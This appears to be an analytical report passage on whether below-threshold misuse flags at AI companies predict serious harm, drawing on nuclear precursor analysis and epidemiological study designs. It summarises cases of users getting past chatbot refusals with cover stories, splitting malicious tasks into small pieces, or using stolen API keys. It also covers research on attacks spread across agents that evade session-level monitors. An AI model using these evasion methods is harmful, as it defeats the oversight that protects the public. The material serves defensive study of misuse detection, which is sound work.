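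Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Because a simple count gives every precursor the same weight, the NRC also tracks an index of total risk.

Core damage is too rare for anyone to check the probabilities directly against a large number of accidents, but engineers can check many of the inputs. Plants test their generators and pumps regularly, so decades of records show how often each type fails. Precursor counts for one type of equipment can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the total. Hunter reports 16 precursors from generator failures in three years, equal to the most in any three-year period of the program, even though precursors overall were near a historic low.

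### Weighting flags by what could have happened

Suppose an AI company records 1,002 flags below its ban threshold in a month. Of these, 1,000 each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in serious harm, and the other two each had a one-in-100 chance.

| Flags | Chance of serious harm from each | Expected serious incidents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 5% |
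| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.020 | 95% |

If the company retrained its classifier and half of the 1,000 disappeared, the flag count would fall by 50% but the expected harm by only about 2%. If a third dangerous case appeared instead, the count would rise by 0.1% and the expected harm by 48%. The raw count is therefore almost useless for tracking expected harm here, even though every flag is accurate.

This result depends on the company knowing that the 1,000 flags are that harmless. If the true chance were one in 10,000 for each, they would account for 0.1 expected incidents, and the two dangerous cases would make up only 17% of the total. It is very hard to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-10,000 event by reading a conversation, and no company has enough serious incidents to check its estimates.

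To score a flag in the way the NRC scores a broken generator, a company would need at least four kinds of information.

| Information | Possible evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's apparent capability | Correct use of technical terms; access to equipment; skilled questions in earlier chats | Users can lie, and the chatbot may supply the missing skill |
| How specific the request was | Quantities, a named target, a place or a date | Novelists and security professionals also need details |
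| Which barriers failed | The model answered; a classifier missed the answer; a banned user returned | The company may not know that a classifier missed something |
| Which barriers remained | Another classifier; a ban; materials that are hard to get; relatives or police who might notice | Many of these are outside the company's view |

Two users might ask about the same toxin and get the same classifier score. One is a student whose general question the chatbot refuses to answer. The other is a trained chemist who has described a laboratory and a grudge, and gets an answer because the safeguards fail. The company might estimate the chance of each remaining step as follows.

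| Step | Student | Chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Intends serious harm | 0.1% | 5% |
| Gets the information | 20% | 100% |
| Manages to make and use the toxin | 1% | 40% |
| Nobody stops the attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of serious harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chemist's case is 10,000 times as dangerous. Intent multiplies the danger by about 50, the ability to make and use the toxin by about 40, and the failed safeguards by about 5.

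Companies would need to revise the estimates regularly. Lack of skill is one of the most important barriers to biological and chemical attacks, and a more capable chatbot could weaken it. If a new model raised the student's chance of making and using the toxin from 1% to 5%, the chance of harm from an identical flag would be five times as high, but a company using last year's flag weights would count it the same as before.

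### The problem of intent

Intent is the weakest part of this calculation because no tested model of it exists. The 5% for the chemist could just as well be 0.5% or 50%, which would put the answer anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10. The NRC can use test records to estimate how often generators fail, but no AI company is known to have published comparable records for people who write such messages.

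People also respond to barriers, unlike generators. If a chatbot refuses a request, a determined user can look for a way around the refusal or try another company's model. Someone who has got past one safeguard is probably better at getting past others. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would then understate the risk that this person gets past all of them, just as it would understate the risk of two generators both failing if they shared the same bad fuel.

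The NRC's precursor program excludes security-related reports from its screening. In 2024, inspectors made a security finding at the Millstone plant in Connecticut that received the same color rating as several of that year's precursors. Hunter lists it as out of scope because it did not increase the risk of core damage. The program therefore has decades of experience with broken equipment and human error, but almost none with people trying to cause harm.

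A company could still use rough categories instead of exact probabilities. A reviewer who can't say whether the chemist's chance of causing harm is 1% or 3% may be confident that the chemist's case deserves attention before the student's. The company should then test whether different reviewers put the same cases in the same category. Bayona and colleagues checked agreement among their observers and excluded five companies where it was too low. Those observers were looking for hazards such as missing guard rails, which are much easier to see than a person's intention.

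To check its safeguards, the company can assume that the user means harm and calculate the chance that the chatbot would have given a dangerous answer. Suppose that in test attacks the model answers 5% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 10% of those answers. A new dangerous request then has a 0.5% chance of getting an answer through. Once the model has started to answer, only the classifier can stop it, so the chance rises to 10%, or 20 times as high. If the user gets that far five times, the chance that at least one answer gets through is about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent.

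These failure rates can be measured, unlike intent. Google's probe for cyberattacks, for example, missed test attacks that developed over several turns about three times as often as short ones, so a near miss in a long conversation was probably closer to causing harm than the same event in a short one. Engineers with limited time should therefore review the answers that the last classifier blocked before the much larger number of requests that the model refused outright.

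## Do sub-threshold flags carry information about serious misuse?

The common-cause hypothesis began as a claim about factory accidents. For AI misuse, it would mean that the people and methods behind serious incidents also produce many of the smaller detections that come before them. Providers' threat reports contain some good examples of this. But unlike factory workers, a careful attacker on a chatbot is trying to cause serious harm while triggering few of those smaller detections.

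### Attackers probe, return and repeat themselves

One of the clearest examples comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. An AI lab wanted to copy Claude's reasoning to train its own model, which Anthropic forbids. It first sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal that reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. This closely resembles the accident pyramid, because thousands of small failures preceded the main attack and had the same cause.

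Other attackers come back after a refusal. Google describes a user who asked its chatbot Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that an attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be taking part in a "capture the flag" exercise, a legal hacking contest, got useful help, and kept using the same story for several weeks. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all requests from a group in Yemen developing guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

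Attackers also reuse material. In some influence operations, which spread political messages under false identities, the operators gave Claude almost the same instructions in hundreds of sessions. One operator in Kenya used a single template for both fake grassroots political posts and shop advertisements. An investigator who recognises the template can connect the sessions, but a match shows only who probably wrote a request, not whether it is dangerous.

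These examples show that attackers sometimes leave early traces, but not how often. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Attackers who succeed at the first attempt are also harder to find, so threat reports probably overrepresent those who left many traces. The reports also leave out people who got a refusal, tried again and lost interest, who may outnumber attackers by thousands to one.

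### Who produces the flags?

No provider appears to have published a breakdown of its sub-threshold flags by type of user, so outsiders can't tell how many come from novelists, students or security professionals. Harmless users probably produce most of them, judging by the false alarms that Reflection AI and Anthropic found over cybersecurity questions and job applicants' CVs. Even when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of the about 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

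Attackers also imitate the people whom classifiers flag by mistake. Google reported in November 2025 that some attackers pose as students or security researchers. If a company learns to ignore flags from students, attackers who pose as students become harder to detect.

Repeated flags distinguish attackers from other users much better if false alarms are random than if the same people keep causing them. Suppose flags occur independently, with a 20% chance per conversation for an attacker and a 1% chance for a harmless user. Over ten conversations, an attacker has a 32% chance of getting at least three flags, and a harmless user has about a 0.011% chance. Three or more flags would multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by about 2,800.

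Now suppose the average flag rate for harmless users is still 1%, but one in 100 of them is a crime novelist whose conversations trigger flags as often as an attacker's. About 0.33% of harmless users would then get at least three flags, and almost all of them would be novelists. Three or more flags would multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by only about 98. If those odds started at 1 to 2 million, they would rise only to about 1 to 20,000. Waiting for more flags would hardly help, because counting them can't distinguish an attacker from a novelist.

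Some of the most dangerous users may look unremarkable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The number of attack techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

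An espionage campaign with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its operators built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. The kind of help users wanted was more informative than the number of techniques they used. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

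This study can't show how well flags separate attackers from other users, because it includes no harmless accounts. The risk scores are Anthropic's own assessments, based partly on its classifiers, and don't measure later harm. An account that used few techniques was probably banned for some other alarming feature, which would weaken the correlation among banned accounts.

### What was visible before each case?

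In cyber misuse, a user's most clearly malicious requests can come before the model gives its most useful help. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI saw Russian-speaking users similarly ask for code step by step after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests.

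Flags can also point to the wrong account. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organizations using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests mixed with those of the real owners. A company that scored each account separately would have been assessing the victims of the theft.

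Anthropic points out that users who openly express malicious intent about biological weapons are often unsophisticated, since an expert can present the same work as ordinary science. Its five published biology cases show that flags can be useful but that classifiers can also miss a lot.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a hidden platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

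In three of the other cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design in two of those, because it built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not specialists from studying new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases therefore show how flags can uncover worrying research, but provide almost no evidence about what comes before a biological attack.

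Fraud often leaves even less to detect in any one message. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companionship app, and Anthropic found no visible deception within any single exchange. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages. In another scam, a few workers identified themselves when they asked for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". Anthropic often stops accounts like those behind the dating apps based on signs of account abuse, such as links to networks that resell access, rather than message content.

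Violence by individuals is probably the harm for which people most want an early warning, but the evidence that flags could provide one is especially thin. The threat reports contain very little about it, since Anthropic's seven areas don't include it and OpenAI's cases mainly concern scams and influence operations. Public evidence comes from isolated cases like Tumbler Ridge. Someone planning violence alone may write about it more openly than a professional fraudster would write about fraud, but so may someone who is angry, frightened or writing a novel.

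Some published cases began with a tip from outside the company rather than a flag. Researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group tipped off Anthropic about an influence operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about the one in Kenya. OpenAI began another investigation after a lead from Meta. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Cases from outside tips could be especially informative because a company could look for earlier flags on accounts that its classifiers had not selected.

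### Adding up weak signals across accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions". In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to do this automatically while an attack was in progress.

They first built an attack that is hard to detect from any single account. A coordinating model splits a hacking task into pieces that look like ordinary engineering and gives them to AI agents on separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks. It caught essentially all of the attacks that stayed within one session.

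Their defence starts with the same kind of monitor, which gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A second model turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system groups related requests from all accounts into clusters. It adds each new request to the cluster with the closest average embedding, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.

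The system then adds up the few highest scores in the cluster. If the total exceeds a threshold, and enough of the requests exceed a minimum score, it sends the most suspicious ones to a language model. That model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. A single request that scores high, but not high enough to be refused outright, can also trigger this check.

Suppose the blocking threshold is 0.8 and the closer check requires three scores of at least 0.4 that add up to more than 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. All three scores are well below the blocking threshold, but they total 1.55, so the language model examines the requests together. Few requests need this check, so the system adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

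To test the system, Brown and colleagues hid attacks on hacking exercises among records of harmless coding and web sessions. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. The test used 50 attack tasks, so the difference is about five attacks.

The system also tended to catch attacks earlier. At a setting that caught 85% of attacks, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection by one measure, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. To catch 85%, the standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations, while the new system refused 4.30%.

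Even the lower false-positive rate of 1.47% would be a serious problem in practice. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the system would refuse about 400 harmless conversations. If only one conversation in a million were harmful, it would refuse about 14,700 harmless ones for each harmful one. By comparison, Anthropic's cascade for weapons had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

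All of the traffic was simulated, and the advantage over a standard monitor shrank as the researchers added much more harmless traffic. One likely reason is that larger clusters contain more suspicious-looking requests by chance. If 1% of harmless requests get a middling score, a cluster of 100 will contain about one, but a cluster of 10,000 will contain about 100. The sum of the highest scores would then trigger the closer check even if no one was attacking. A real service could have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

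Six testers also spent two months attacking successive versions of the system through more than 1,000 user IDs. They could confuse it by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, because this scattered related requests across several clusters. But they tended to reuse variants of the same attack, and the system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This happened even with ordinary attempts to get around the safeguards, which the researchers had not designed the system to catch. The testers' reuse of attacks is good evidence that attackers repeat themselves, though six people working through a fixed set of tasks may do so more than unrelated criminals would.

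### Does the first flag come at a useful moment?

A flag that comes after the damage is of limited use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent read malicious instructions in content such as an email.

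For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window", which begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ignores where in the transcript the high score occurs. On the split-up tasks, four monitors that all used the same language model had these results:

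| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

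The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. Even the monitor with the best timing put its first flag in the window only about half the time. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose a separate threshold for each of the last two columns, with a false-positive limit of 10%. When they set thresholds on other data, the timing results fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

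Most of the badly timed flags came too early, which could be an advantage for a leading indicator. Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, and that only one came before any harmful content. Some of these flags may have been real precursors. They could justify a closer look at the conversation, but stopping the agent that early could also interrupt legitimate work that begins the same way.

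The benchmark also includes 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the start of the harm window. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but a company that wants to learn who is attempting harmful actions, even when the attempts fail, might want to record them.

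A single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, so real attacks may look different. The benchmark also measures timing within one session. A monitor that flags an attack 20 messages before it succeeds could be very useful for blocking that attack, but it might not help predict one next month.

### Finding a campaign is easier than forecasting one

Combining weak flags can help a company find a campaign that is already under way. This only requires the pieces of the campaign to resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic. To be useful for forecasting, weak flags would have to help the company predict who will later cause serious harm better than it can from what it already knows.

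One of OpenAI's cases shows why this is hard to establish. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refused request did come before the operation, but the posts that OpenAI could find attracted almost no attention, so this was hardly a serious incident.

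OpenAI could connect the refused request to the later activity only because the user came back and described it. Most people who carry on elsewhere after a refusal won't tell the company.

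## How can a provider test whether flagged accounts go on to serious misuse?

To learn whether flagged users are more likely to go on to serious misuse, a company has to follow a large group of accounts, including many it never flagged, and compare how often serious misuse occurs among flagged and unflagged accounts. Epidemiologists call this a cohort study and use it, for example, to compare cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers. Only the AI companies can easily run one, because they hold the scores and the account histories. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared several specialised monitoring tools, but its researchers had no access to the main AI companies' in-house systems and knew of no public evaluations of them.

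### Setting up the study

The provider should write down what counts as a serious outcome before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise staff could count a flagged user who did something fairly bad and leave out an unflagged user who did the same. Each kind of misuse needs its own definition, because a combined count would probably be mostly fraud, and the provider would learn little about violence from it. A later ban is a poor choice of outcome because the same classifier may have led to the ban, so the study would partly measure the classifier's consistency.

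The company then freezes the classifier and the band of scores it wants to test. It can keep improving the version that protects the live service, as long as it also runs the frozen version on the study accounts. It also needs a fixed rule for combining an account's conversation scores into one result, such as the highest score or the number of flags. The choice of rule matters most for attacks spread over many sessions. *Magnet* (2026) found that session-by-session checks miss these attacks.

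On a chosen date, the provider enrols every active account and sorts them into flagged and unflagged groups using only scores from, say, the previous 90 days. An account that gets its first flag two months later stays in the unflagged group. If the provider moved it, a flag raised in the middle of an attack would count as a successful prediction of that attack.

The provider follows every account for the same length of time, perhaps 12 months. The Tumbler Ridge attack happened about eight months after OpenAI flagged the attacker's account, so a study with only six months of follow-up would have recorded that user as harmless.

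Reviewers then decide which users had a serious outcome, without knowing the scores. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical research, concluded that trials probably exaggerate a treatment's benefits when the people judging outcomes know who received it. The scores can still influence reviewers if the person who prepares the case file has seen them. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that a summary can overstate or understate an event, passing on its writer's bias. An AI company would need to leave highlighted passages and earlier reviewers' notes out of the case file. Even then, a transcript full of refusals would suggest to the reviewer that the account had been flagged.

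Finally, the company repeats the test, with the same rules, on accounts from a later period. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer et al., 2024) describes testing a model on new data as important but often neglected. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports such a test, in which the model still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79. But the odds of the outcome had risen to about a third above what the model predicted, and chatbot misuse probably changes faster than lung disease.

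Data from a later period still provides a fairly easy test, since the company, the product and many of the users are the same. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes this as a weak form of validation. A result that held up at another AI company would be much more convincing.

### An invented result

Suppose a million accounts are active on January 1. In the previous 90 days, 20,000 of them scored in the band just below the ban threshold, and the other 980,000 scored lower. Over the next 12 months, 59 users have a serious outcome.

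| Accounts on January 1 | Number | Serious outcomes | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the band | 20,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Below the band | 980,000 | 49 | 0.5 |

The rate ratio is the rate in the band divided by the rate outside it, which is 10. With so few outcomes, chance could easily have made it higher or lower. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

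√(1/10 + 1/49) ≈ 0.35

Multiplying and dividing 10 by e^(1.96 × 0.35), or about 2, gives an interval of about 5 to 20. If the study has no other errors, flagged users were clearly at higher risk.

Yet 49 of the 59 outcomes, or 83%, came from outside the band. Accounts there had a tenth of the risk, but they were 49 times as numerous. Recall was therefore only 17%, so even a perfect intervention on every account in the band would have prevented at most about one in six serious outcomes. The positive predictive value was also very low, because only one in 2,000 accounts in the band had a serious outcome. A company's announcement that "flagged users are ten times as dangerous" would be true but would probably mislead most readers.

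The company should also report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Based on this study, it would predict a 0.05% risk for each account in the band. If 20 of 20,000 similar accounts had serious outcomes the following year, the actual rate would be 0.1%, twice the forecast, even if the rate ratio was still 10. Calibration matters when weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, because that decision depends on the actual risk.

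The company should publish the full range of lead times, not just the average, and say how many were long enough for it to act. If five of the ten users caused harm one day after their first flag and the other five did so 119 days after it, the average would be 60 days, but a team that takes a week to review a case could have acted in time in only half the cases. Whether a flag comes in time within a single conversation is a separate question.

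A real study should be larger than this example. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 outcomes, and ideally 200 or more. At the example's invented rate, that would take 1.7 to 3.4 million accounts, which a large provider has. Studying violence would be much harder. With 50 attackers per 100 million accounts, as in the earlier example about referrals, the provider would need 200 million accounts to observe 100 attacks in a year.

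A small study can be misleading even when the model is good. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows this with 100 simulated studies of 100 patients each. The model's predictions were correct by design, but chance alone could make it look badly calibrated in a single study.

### Does the flag add anything?

Statisticians use the term incremental validity for how much flags improve a forecast based on what the company already knows. That forecast might use simple predictors such as the account's age, how heavily the person uses the chatbot, and whether the account is linked to one the company banned earlier. Heavy use deserves particular attention, as hours worked did in the mining studies, because someone who has more conversations has more chances both to trigger a flag and to misuse the chatbot.

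Suppose 24,000 of the same million accounts share a device or payment card with an account that the company banned.

| Linked to a banned account? | In the band? | Accounts | Serious outcomes | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8,000 | 9 | 11.3 |
| Yes | No | 16,000 | 9 | 5.6 |
| No | Yes | 12,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| No | No | 964,000 | 40 | 0.4 |

The totals haven't changed, so the overall rate ratio for the flag is still 10, but the ratio is only 2 among both linked and unlinked accounts when each group is considered separately. Most of the flag's apparent predictive power arose because linked accounts were much more likely both to be in the band and to have serious outcomes.

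The link alone predicts serious outcomes better than the flag does. Linked accounts had serious outcomes at about 18 times the rate of unlinked ones and produced 31% of the total, compared with 17% for accounts in the band. The flag might still add something, since flagged accounts had twice the risk in both groups, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.6, so a study of this size couldn't rule out that the flag adds nothing.

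The company should choose its simple predictors in advance and build two forecasts, one using only those predictors and one that adds the flags. It can then compare the forecasts on the later period, for example by counting how many serious outcomes each would catch if reviewers had time for 1,000 accounts. An increase in that count is easier to interpret than a small rise in AUC.

### A cheaper design

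Following a million accounts takes little work if the scores already exist, but rescoring a year of conversations with a better classifier or having people read the account histories takes much more. A nested case-control study reduces this work by comparing everyone in the cohort who had a serious outcome with a small random sample of the others.

For each case, the company picks controls from accounts that were still active and had not yet had a serious outcome on that case's date. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* calls this "risk set sampling" and notes that it keeps the order of events clear, because the records of possible causes predate the outcome. With ten controls for each of the 59 cases, the company would examine 649 histories instead of a million.

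About 2% of all accounts are in the band, so about 12 of the 590 controls should be.

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| In the band | 10 | 12 |
| Below the band | 49 | 578 |

The odds ratio is (10 × 578) ÷ (49 × 12), or about 9.8, very close to the cohort's rate ratio of 10. The two agree because the odds ratio estimates the rate ratio when controls are chosen this way, even if the outcome is common, as *Cardiac glycosides use and the risk of lung cancer* explains. The 95% interval widens to about 4 to 24, a modest loss of precision given that the provider examines less than a thousandth of the accounts.

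The lung cancer study also shows how to avoid mistaking part of an event for a warning of it. The study required at least a year of follow-up for every case and control, because a drug someone started taking last month is unlikely to have caused the cancer doctors found today. An AI company could similarly ignore flags from the last week or month before an attack, when the user may already have been carrying it out.

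The researchers matched controls to cases by age, sex and the date they entered the study. An AI company could match on things like country or language. If it wants to know how well account age or earlier bans predict misuse, it shouldn't match on those, because matching would remove the differences between cases and controls that it wants to measure.

An ordinary case-control study can't give the actual rates of misuse because the researchers decide how many cases and controls to include, as *Study design* points out. A nested case-control study avoids this problem because the provider knows how many accounts the controls represent. To study several kinds of misuse, the provider could use the case-cohort design described in *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies*. It would draw one random group of accounts at the start, add all the cases from outside that group, and reuse the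 group for each comparison.

With any of these designs, the company still has to identify which of the million users had a serious outcome, and its own safeguards make that difficult.

### When bans and refusals prevent the outcome

Suppose 20 people in the band would have caused serious harm, but the company bans ten of them in time. If it counts only completed harm, it will record ten outcomes instead of 20 and report a rate ratio of 10 instead of 20. If the classifier helped the company stop all 20, it would seem to have flagged nobody dangerous.

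Doctors have the same problem with risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of QRISK3, a score for the risk of blood clots. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe blood pressure drugs, which lower the risk. If researchers then fit a new model to those patients, it will underestimate how dangerous high blood pressure is. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes such scores as "victims of their own success". According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), a score that seems to get worse at separating high-risk from low-risk people after its introduction may even be doing some good.

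Leaving banned accounts out of the study doesn't solve the problem, because the company probably banned the people who worried it most. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain that researchers must either include people who received the intervention, which may have changed their outcomes, or exclude them and study a group that is no longer typical. Researchers can sometimes correct for the exclusion by giving more weight to people who were likely to get the intervention but didn't. But if everyone above a threshold gets the intervention, no such people exist.

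The definition of a serious incident partly solves this problem because it also covers confirmed cases of prevented harm, but someone then has to judge what a banned user would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar approach for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models on known outcomes where these were available and on experts' judgements for the uncertain patients.

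An AI company should give a range instead of treating judgements about what banned users would have done as facts. Suppose it banned 200 of the 20,000 accounts in the band during the year, before any of those users had a serious outcome. The band's total number of serious outcomes stays at 10 if none of them would have had one, and rises to 210 if all of them would have. That range is too wide to be useful, but if investigators think that between 5 and 15 of them would have, the rate ratio is between 15 and 25. The company would have to treat bans outside the band the same way.

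Investigators may be too quick to believe that the people they banned were dangerous. To check this, the company could mix in old cases in which it took no action, hide the records after a certain date, and compare the investigators' predictions with what those users went on to do. For refused requests, it could also count serious attempts as a separate outcome, whether or not they succeeded.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of an intervention by comparing cases just above and just below its threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, did this with 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just on either side of a threshold were very similar, so the intervention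 probably caused any sudden difference in what happened next. Users broke the rules less often after Facebook deleted a comment, while hiding comments had little effect.

An AI company could use this method, called regression discontinuity, to measure how ending a chat or pausing an account changes what the user does next. The company could then estimate how many flagged users would have continued without the intervention. The method works less well for bans, because the company can't observe most users after banning them. It also describes only users near the threshold and needs many outcomes, so it suits repeated attempts at misuse better than violent attacks.

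### Misuse that nobody looked for

Reviewers spend most of their time on high scores, so most of the serious misuse they find is there. Suppose they find all ten serious outcomes in the band but only five of the 49 outside it. The rate ratio would appear to be 98 instead of 10, and recall 67% instead of 17%. The company might then overestimate how well the flags provide early warning, because its reviewers rarely checked accounts outside the band.

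In medicine this is called verification bias, and it arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. Machine learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank that learns whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two problems and traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

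Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that uses the patients who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others were ill (explained in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*). If 2% of the tested patients with a negative screening result had the disease, then about 2% of the untested patients with that result probably had it too. This works only if the tested patients were typical of everyone with the same result. Reviewers at an AI provider may open a low-scoring case because of a tip, a news story or a hunch, and may not record why, so the cases they review may not be typical. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded reasons like these can make an evaluation misleading.

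Reweighting also fails for cases that had no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) found that standard corrections for selective labels often don't work, even when the records contain every relevant fact. A company that never reviews cases scoring below 0.2 can't learn from its existing reviews how much misuse it is missing there.

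The remedy is to choose some low-scoring accounts at random and review them. The company doesn't have to give every account the same chance of selection, as long as every chance is above zero and it records what the chance was. Each serious case that reviewers find then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the serious cases found

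Suppose the company splits the 980,000 accounts below the band into two groups and reviews more of the higher-scoring one.

| Score | Accounts | Chance of review | Accounts reviewed | Serious cases found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80,000 | 1 in 4 | 20,000 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Below 0.2 | 900,000 | 1 in 25 | 36,000 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The estimate of 49 is correct, and the rate ratio is back to 10. But half of the total depends on a single case. If reviewers had found none among the lowest scores, the estimate would have been 24 and the rate ratio about 20. If they had found two, the estimate would have been 74 and the rate ratio about 7. Random review removes the bias, but when misuse is this rare, the company needs a very large sample for a precise estimate.

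Pinterest uses this method daily to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system samples items at random, favoring those that many people saw or that a safety model scored as risky. A small minimum weight gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being selected. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

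Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, making an item's chance of selection proportional to its score cut the width of the uncertainty interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because low-scoring violations were so unlikely to be sampled that each one selected had to represent a very large number of them.

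Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, which makes tens of thousands of labels a day affordable. When misuse is rare, though, the labeller's false alarms can swamp the real cases, just as a classifier's can. Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

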